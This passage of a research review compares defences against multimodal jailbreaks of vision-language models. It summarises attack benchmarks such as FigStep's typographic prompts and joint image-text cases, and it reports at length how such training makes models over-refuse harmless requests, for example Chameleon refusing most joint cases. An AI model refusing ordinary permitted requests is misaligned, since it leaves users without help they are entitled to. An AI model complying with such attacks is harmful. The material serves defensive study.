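| None | 58.1 | 45.1 | 16.3 | 30.7 |
| VLGuard | 0.5 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 59.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| Self-guided | 1.7 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

Self-guided training had slightly lower attack success than Think-in-Safety and much lower over-refusal. But its over-refusal rate of 55.9% was still far above the untrained model's 30.7%. It avoided only about two fifths of the increase that Think-in-Safety caused.

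The improvement also depends on the benchmark. In MMSafetyAware, the model sees a picture and a sentence and must classify the sentence as safe or unsafe, which tests how well it judges safety more than how readily it helps. Self-guided training did 24.5 points better than Think-in-Safety on MMSafetyAware, but only 7.0 points better on MOSSBench, which contains ordinary requests. MSR-Align refused fewer harmless prompts on MOSSBench than either method, although more attacks succeeded against it.

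Of the three types of harmless prompt in MOSSBench, the model did worst after self-guided training on "negated harm", in which the picture shows something dangerous alongside a sign discouraging it, such as a prohibition symbol. The model refused 71.8% of these prompts, compared with 62.0% after Think-in-Safety and 17.0% before training. Yousaf and colleagues suggest that it overlooks the symbol. If so, it is reacting to the dangerous object rather than to the picture's meaning, even though it wrote its own training answers.

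#### How much the separate steps matter

Guiding the reasoning and the answer separately seems to make the model much safer. The trained model's attack success rate on FigStep's typographic prompts was 2.0% with the full procedure, compared with 61.5% when the researchers combined both instructions in a single step. The rate was 29.1% when they guided only the answer and 44.0% when they guided only the reasoning, so safe reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

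These single-step versions also lacked the first draft, which mattered on its own. In a test with 3,412 training examples, removing the draft raised attack success on FigStep from 9.6% to 28.8% and over-refusal on MMSafetyAware from 59.4% to 76.6%. Oddly, the complete method's attack success was almost five times as high with this smaller training set as with the full one, so small differences between versions may not mean much.

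It is less certain that using the model's own refusals reduced over-refusal. The self-guided version also used the model's own answers to harmless prompts, which could preserve its willingness to help even if another model wrote all the refusals. Training on refusals from one source and harmless-prompt answers from the other would show which change mattered.

Other results were mixed. On R1-OneVision, another reasoning model, self-guided training led to less over-refusal than Think-in-Safety (58.7% versus 69.5%) but a higher attack success rate (2.6% versus 1.3%). On BeaverTails-V, self-guided training cut LLaVA-CoT's harmful responses from 61.8% to 30.0%, which is still much higher than the results on the main benchmarks would suggest.

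### Harmless and harmful prompts side by side

A low attack success rate and a low over-refusal rate are easier to interpret when the harmful and harmless prompts are similar. MOSSBench includes both harmless prompts and a harmful contrast set, and the October 2026 study *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports results on both. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B mainly to refuse harmful requests to locate something in an image, then tested them on MOSSBench's ordinary questions.

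They compared this training with a safety instruction placed before each conversation. Each method had two versions. In one, the model refuses in words. In the other, it may return dummy coordinates, so that software expecting a location can still read the output. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused and the $d'$ calculated from those percentages.

| Safety measure | Qwen3-VL, harmless | Qwen3-VL, harmful | Qwen3-VL, $d'$ | VisionReasoner, harmless | VisionReasoner, harmful | VisionReasoner, $d'$ |
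|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 73.8 | 1.66 | 2.3 | 48.0 | 1.95 |
| Instruction | 27.7 | 85.2 | 1.64 | 5.3 | 61.9 | 1.92 |
| Instruction, dummy coordinates | 40.3 | 89.8 | 1.52 | 5.7 | 62.3 | 1.89 |
| Training | 24.7 | 85.2 | 1.73 | 13.0 | 80.3 | 1.98 |
| Training, dummy coordinates | 27.0 | 82.0 | 1.53 | 9.0 | 77.0 | 2.08 |

Every measure made both models refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. $d'$ barely changed, and with about 300 harmless prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On this benchmark, the training mostly made the models stricter and did little to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For Qwen3-VL, the training did about as well as a short instruction.

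The training worked much better on requests like those it covered. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmful location requests from VLSU rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, and its refusal rate for harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 3.7%. The instructions did far worse. A developer who measured only this kind of request would conclude that the training caused almost no extra over-refusal, and would miss the extra nine refusals per hundred harmless prompts on MOSSBench.

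A stricter model may still be preferable, depending on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, training would make Qwen3-VL refuse about 11 more harmful prompts and about 930 more harmless ones in every 10,000 prompts. Real harmless prompts are mostly much easier than MOSSBench's, so the model would wrongly refuse far fewer in practice, but even a small increase in over-refusal can matter when most prompts are harmless.

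The study also shows which harmless examples limit the damage. The main Qwen3-VL training set had only 120 refusals, along with 1,400 harmless requests on safety-related subjects and 1,548 ordinary object-location tasks. The model itself generated the answers to the 1,400 harmless requests, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

When they left out those 1,400 requests, Qwen3-VL refused 91.3% of MOSSBench's harmless prompts, even though ordinary tasks still outnumbered refusals by almost 13 to 1. Ordinary data had helped LLaVA-1.5 a good deal in experiments by Zong and colleagues, but here the harmless examples had to resemble the refused requests more closely. They also had to take the same form as the test requests. When the training data had no safety-related examples, harmful or harmless, that asked for a written answer, Qwen3-VL refused 55.0% of the harmless prompts.

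The study also cites results from the SafeGRPO paper for a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's refusal rate on harmless MOSSBench prompts rose from 21.0% to 95.0% after training on VLGuard and to 64.0% after training on Think-in-Safety. These figures are close to those for LLaVA-CoT, so the severe over-refusal isn't limited to one model.

### Does Chameleon refuse everything?

Chameleon, a unified model from Meta, has the highest safety score in Uni-SafeBench, Peng and colleagues' benchmark of malicious requests. They rated 99.31% of its responses as safe, and 82.67% were explicit refusals. They had no access to its image generation, so these figures cover only the five tasks with written answers.

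Chameleon also had the lowest usefulness score, an accuracy of 0.245 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model refuses indiscriminately, which is plausible, but neither score tests this directly. Uni-SafeBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score the same as one that recognised every harmful request.

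The usefulness score has more than one explanation too. If Chameleon refused a share $r$ of the MMBench questions and answered the others with accuracy $a$, and refusals counted as wrong, then

$$(1-r)\,a = 0.245.$$

If the model refused no questions, $a$ would be 24.5%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, and if it refused half of them, $a$ would be 49%. The published score is equally consistent with a weak model that answers everything and a more capable model that often refuses.

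Results on text show that Chameleon does not refuse everything. It scored 0.508 on MMLU, a text-only multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to the 0.515 of DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, an ordinary chatbot model. A model that refused every question could not score that high.

The refusal rates by task support the narrower claim that pictures make Chameleon refuse. It explicitly refused 45.6% of harmful text-only requests, but 93.0% of joint cases, in which the image and the text each look harmless alone. A model that refused because it recognised harm would probably refuse more often when the harm was stated openly. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat shows this more usual pattern, explicitly refusing 65.1% of the text-only requests and 0.3% of the joint cases. Gemini 2.5 explicitly refused 13.1% of the joint cases.

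Chameleon explicitly refused 93.0% of the joint cases, which weak ability alone can't explain. Weak ability could still explain some of its other safe responses, because the judge also counts an irrelevant answer as safe. More than half of Chameleon's responses to harmful text requests were safe without being explicit refusals. Measuring how often Chameleon refuses harmless versions of the joint cases, and how many of its wrong answers on MMBench are refusals, would settle most of the question.

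## Methods that use no harmful image-text pairs

Harmful image-text pairs are expensive to collect, and training on them often makes models refuse too much, so several teams have tried to avoid using them. If a model already refuses harmful text and understands images, a small correction might make it refuse harmful prompts that combine text and images. Textual unlearning, which trains on text alone, was an early attempt. Other methods teach the model to refuse harmless questions about images, or adjust its internal activations while it runs.

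### Refusing harmless questions

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, attribute the weakness to compliance bias. In the visual training data of models such as LLaVA, almost every prompt with an image gets a full answer. A model trained on this data could learn to answer all image prompts even if it can still distinguish the harmful ones. If so, it mainly needs training on some refusals paired with images, and the content of those images hardly matters.

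The researchers fine-tuned four LLaVA models on altered versions of VLGuard, mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples. One version left out the harmless pairs, another replaced the harmful images with random harmless ones, and a third used the same short refusal every time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on each version cut the attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.2% or less on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0% on FigStep. The main exception was a model built on Llama 3, on which 38.4% of FigStep attacks still succeeded after training with random images.

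These tests may be too easy to show which parts of the data matter. FigStep uses the same typed sentence throughout, and when every version scores close to zero, the scores can't show which dataset is better. The version with random images also kept VLGuard's harmful text.

Wang and colleagues then removed the harmful content altogether. They took 2,000 questions about medical images from a dataset called LLaVA-Med, replaced the answers with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and added 5,000 ordinary examples. Refusals made up 28.6% of the mixture. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a refusal of $m$ tokens, the loss on these examples was

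$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p\left(x^{*}_{n+1:n+m} \mid x_{1:n}\right),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt and $x^{*}$ is the refusal. The target left out the final full stop and the marker that ends an answer, so the trained model could continue with a reason of its own.

The table shows attack success on the two image benchmarks and responses to XSTest's typed questions, in percent.

| Model | Refusal data | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions refused |
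|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 96.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Medical questions | 5.6 | 0.2 | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| Yi-VL-6B | None | 93.5 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 41.5 |
| Yi-VL-6B | VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 93.0 |
| Yi-VL-6B | Medical questions | 3.6 | 3.2 | 89.2 | 67.0 |

The medical refusals worked almost as well as VLGuard against the image attacks and caused less over-refusal on typed questions. They were less effective than VLGuard at making the models refuse harmful typed questions, which the researchers expected because the data contained no safety knowledge.

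Wang and colleagues argue that a model unable to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones would have refused all image prompts at about the same rate, roughly 29%. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused more than 94% of the attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed. They conclude that the model could already make this distinction.

But the model may also have learned to tell harmful questions from harmless ones by their form, refusing anything that looks different from the 5,000 ordinary examples it was trained to answer. It answered 99.9% of harmless questions from the dataset that supplied those examples, but only 88.4% of harmless questions from MMInstruct. After VLGuard training, it answered 99.0% of the MMInstruct questions.

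The supplement to *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* tests refusals made from LLaVA's own training questions instead of medical ones. With 2,000 of these refusals, accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, fell from 70.1% to 55.2%. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 16.9%, three times as high as with the medical refusals. With 1,000 refusals, accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points, but attack success was 29.8%. The medical refusals probably worked better partly because medical questions are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones.

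The scoring also makes the attacks look more harmful than they were. Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which gave the 96.4% attack success rate for untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. Llama Guard classified only 33.9% of the answers as harmful, partly because it doesn't flag topics such as financial advice and health. One of the paper's examples of a successful defence is a refusal to write about signs of arthritis, which is close to the medical questions the model had just learned to refuse.

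The content of refusal examples seems to matter more when refusals are rare. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmless refusals into LLaVA's full visual training, FigStep attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time, even when refusals made up 5% of the data. Zong and colleagues had stopped all FigStep attacks with VLGuard, which includes harmful examples, at only 0.3% of the data. Compliance bias may explain much of the model's vulnerability, but harmful examples apparently teach it what to refuse with far less data.

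### Steering with a refusal direction from text

A refusal direction makes it possible to change a model's behaviour without training it at all. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* computes one from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts. At a given layer, the researchers average the model's activations for the harmful prompts it refused, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and for the harmless prompts it accepted, $\mu_{\text{acc}}$. The direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

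$$d = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The simplest way to use it is to amplify whatever tendency to refuse is already there:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\langle h, \hat{d}\rangle\,\hat{d}.$$

Here $h$ is the activations for a new prompt, $\langle h,\hat{d}\rangle$ measures how far they already point towards refusal, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At most layers, this made models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones. But at one layer of Gemma 3, the model also refused 96.4% of the harmless images.

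The researchers found that images push the activations towards refusal whether or not they show anything harmful. To estimate this common push, they gave the model plain images in random colours and averaged the activations. They then subtracted that average, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, from the activations for each real prompt:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}.$$

Suppose a plain coloured image scores 4 along the refusal direction, a photo of a kitchen scores 3 and a photo of a bomb scores 6. Without the correction, all three scores are positive, so steering pushes all three images towards refusal. The correction subtracts the plain image's score of 4, which leaves the kitchen at −1 and the bomb at 2.

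The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only when the corrected score is positive:

$$s = \max\left(0, \langle h_c,\hat{d}\rangle\right)\hat{d}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s.$$

It also sets the strength automatically, using the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of the two text averages, which the researchers centre as well:

$$r = \min\left(\lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{acc}}\rVert, \lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{\lVert s\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

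The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The aim is to keep the steered activations near those the model produces for real text. But because $\alpha$ divides by the length of $s$, the push has length $r$ almost regardless of how far the score is above zero. A harmless image that scores only slightly above zero therefore gets a full push towards refusal. MARS makes this change at only one layer, and only while the model produces the first token of its answer. The researchers choose that layer without using harmful images.

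The correction reduced the share of harmless images that the model Molmo2 refused from 99.2% to 7.3%. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

The table shows results for the study's other four models before and after steering. The first three result columns are refusal rates and the last is accuracy on MMMU's university-level questions, all in percent.

| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images | Harmful videos | MMMU |
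|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | – | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

A direction computed from text clearly affects how models respond to images and videos. But the image test is a questionable measure of safety because models are asked only for a caption, and refusing to describe a harmful picture counts as a success, even though a historian or a blind user might need that description. The video test is closer to real misuse because it pairs unsafe videos with requests that sound harmless, such as asking how to reproduce what the video shows.

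After steering, Qwen3.5 still captioned almost all harmless images but lost 12.6 points on MMMU, so a low refusal rate on harmless images doesn't show that a model has kept its other abilities. The study didn't test boundary-safe prompts, which would probably have revealed more over-refusal.

Steering with MARS also didn't consistently match SASA, a method that trains a safety classifier on harmful multimodal data. On videos, SASA did far better than MARS with InternVL3.5, which refused 76.9% of the time under SASA, but worse with Qwen3-VL, which refused 40.3% of the time. SASA also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of harmless images.

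### Methods that need a few harmful pairs

Xiao and colleagues also start from refusals of text, but they aim at prompts in which the text is harmless. Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), takes the average activations for harmful text that the model refuses and subtracts the average for risky image-text prompts that it fails to refuse:

$$v = \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{pair}}.$$

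Xiao and colleagues compute $v$ at many layers and token positions, add each version to the model's activations, and measure how much more likely a refusal becomes. They keep the version that increases refusals most on risky pairs relative to harmless ones. On the two models they examined, the most selective versions came from layers just before those where adding $v$ makes the model refuse almost anything. They take this as a sign that $v$ makes the model more aware of danger rather than simply making it refuse.

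They then adjust $v$ while keeping the model's weights fixed, which takes about half an hour on four GPUs. The training penalises any loss of effect on risky prompts and any change in the model's behaviour on harmless ones. It uses 300 harmful pairs from VLSBench, so SRT still needs such data, but far less of it. Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers to 80.2% of SIUO's joint cases with all the training data and 75.8% with a quarter of it.

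SRT worked well on joint cases. On SIUO, unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma-3-12B. On HoliSafe's joint cases, attack success for the same two models fell from 56.7% to 19.4% and from 82.2% to 21.6%, respectively. InternVL2-8B improved less on SIUO, from 61.7% to 41.3%. The drop from 34.1% to 1.5% on VLSBench is less informative than these results because VLSBench supplied the harmful training pairs.

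Steering raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement didn't come only from blunt refusals. In one case, the user wants to ask a friend to play the piano with both hands, but the photo shows that the friend has only one. The original model wrote a cheerful invitation, while the steered model pointed out the problem but wrongly called the limb difference hemiplegia, a form of paralysis.

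SRT's effect on harmless prompts is less clear. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, rose from 64.4 to 65.0, but the harmless training data consisted of the same 217 questions. Its score on L-Bench, a separate test of general helpfulness, fell only from 95.1 to 94.0. Neither test focuses on boundary-safe prompts.

In *SafetyReminder* (AAAI 2026), Tang, Xin and colleagues intervene while the model is writing its answer. They noticed that models often give harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal, a pattern they call delayed safety awareness. Their remedy is a learned safety prompt, which consists of four lists of numbers that take the place of tokens but don't correspond to any words.

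After every 16 tokens, the system temporarily adds this prompt to the unfinished answer, and a classifier checks the model's activations for signs of danger. If the score is above 0.8, the prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes the prompt and the answer continues.

The classifier learns from text alone, but training the safety prompt takes 256 harmful image-text examples from SPA-VL and 256 harmless ones. The loss is

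$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful beginning and continue normally after a harmless one. The second trains the prompt to produce activations that the classifier can sort correctly.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success fell from 74.9% to 2.6% on FigStep and from 58.2% to 12.7% on MM-SafetyBench. The model's MM-Vet score barely changed, and its refusal rate on MM-Vet questions rose from 2.3% to 3.7%. But when the researchers trained the prompt on the second term alone, which makes danger easy to detect in the activations but doesn't teach the model to refuse, average attack success over four tests was 74.7%, close to the 78.4% without any defence.

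Checking the answer as the model writes it helps when the answer becomes openly harmful. It may help less with a request to make a label saying "Tom" for Priya's lunch box, because the answer could be the single word "Tom", which is harmless by itself and would be finished before the first check.

### Joint cases and picture output

All four methods were tested on prompts with neutral text and harmful images, so text leakage can't explain all of their success. Only SRT was tested on benchmarks built around joint cases.

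| Method | Harmful image-text pairs used | Harmful image, neutral text | Joint-case benchmark | Picture output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of medical questions | None | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MARS | None | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SRT | 300 | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Learned safety prompt | 256 | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Some leakage remains in MM-SafetyBench, where one prompt, for instance, asks how to do the pictured activity without leaving a trace. FigStep and part of MM-SafetyBench also put harmful words in the image, which may make these prompts easier for text-based refusals to catch.

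In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by pairing the same neutral request for steps with either a harmful picture or an image of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of requests with harmful pictures and 89.2% of those with images of harmful text. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the rates were 10.4% and 61.7%. A defence's success on images of text is therefore a poor guide to how it handles photographs.

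These methods all work by making a written refusal more likely, but many open unified models, such as Janus-Pro, can't write a refusal when the user requests a picture. None of these results therefore shows that the methods would stop a unified model from making a harmful picture. A developer could apply the same methods to a language model that decides whether to start the image generator, but would need to test that separately.

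### Seeing a danger and connecting it to the request

A model may comply with a harmful mixed-modal prompt because it represents the harm internally but fails to act on it, or because it recognises the picture and the text separately without combining them. Steering with a text direction suits the first failure, but in the second there may be no representation of the harm to amplify. MARS makes no change when the corrected activations don't point towards refusal.

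For harmful pictures with neutral questions, the first explanation fits much of the evidence. Xiao and colleagues found that models often name the dangerous object and then help anyway. MARS can turn many of these answers into refusals without learning from any harmful pictures.

Cases where safety depends on the image and text together look different. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied them with pairs of images that differ only in one small region. In one pair, a traffic light is either green or red, and the user asks whether it is safe to cross. The researchers asked three models to judge whether each combination of image and text was safe, and separately asked about the edited detail, such as whether the light was red.

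The models judged 78 of 180 unsafe combinations as safe, and in 61 of those cases they answered the question about the detail correctly. The models had explicit instructions to judge safety, so a habit of answering every image prompt can't easily explain these mistakes. However, their general caution varied. InternVL3-8B missed 39 of 60 unsafe images and wrongly flagged 8 safe ones, while Gemma-3-12B missed 15 and wrongly flagged 22.

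To find where the information was lost, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on the safe image into its run on the unsafe one. They measured how much of the safe verdict this restored:

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}_u - P_u}{P_s - P_u}.$$

$P_s$ and $P_u$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict in the two original runs, and $\tilde{P}_u$ is the probability after copying. If $R$ is close to 1, the copied activations carried the information that decided the verdict.

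When the models judged a pair correctly, this information passed from the edited part of the image to the text after the image in the middle layers, and then to the last token, where the answer begins. When they detected the hazard but missed its significance, for example by not connecting the red light to the question about crossing, the information didn't pass properly from the image to the text. VLSU also reports errors on pairs whose image and text the models had each interpreted correctly, which points to the same kind of failure.

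Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues partly repaired the connection by strengthening the text's attention to the parts of the image that pushed most strongly towards an "unsafe" verdict. This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. None of four other methods recovered more than 18.

They also found that a single direction controls the verdict whether the decisive detail is in the text or the image. Li and colleagues seem to disagree, since they could capture text safety in about five directions but needed at least 50 for visual safety. Silencing a small set of text safety neurons, 88 per model on average, reduced refusals, while silencing the few visual ones they found had no consistent effect. But the studies measured different things. One asked models for a safety verdict, and the other looked at whether they refused unprompted. Models may reach a verdict in much the same way for text and images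 once they have connected the evidence, but fail to make that connection reliably for images.

SRT succeeds on joint cases, but it is unclear which failure it corrects. Xiao and colleagues report that their direction increases attention to dangerous parts of the image, which could help the model combine them with the text. The direction could also make the model more cautious about everything. Testing the same requests with harmless images would help distinguish these explanations.
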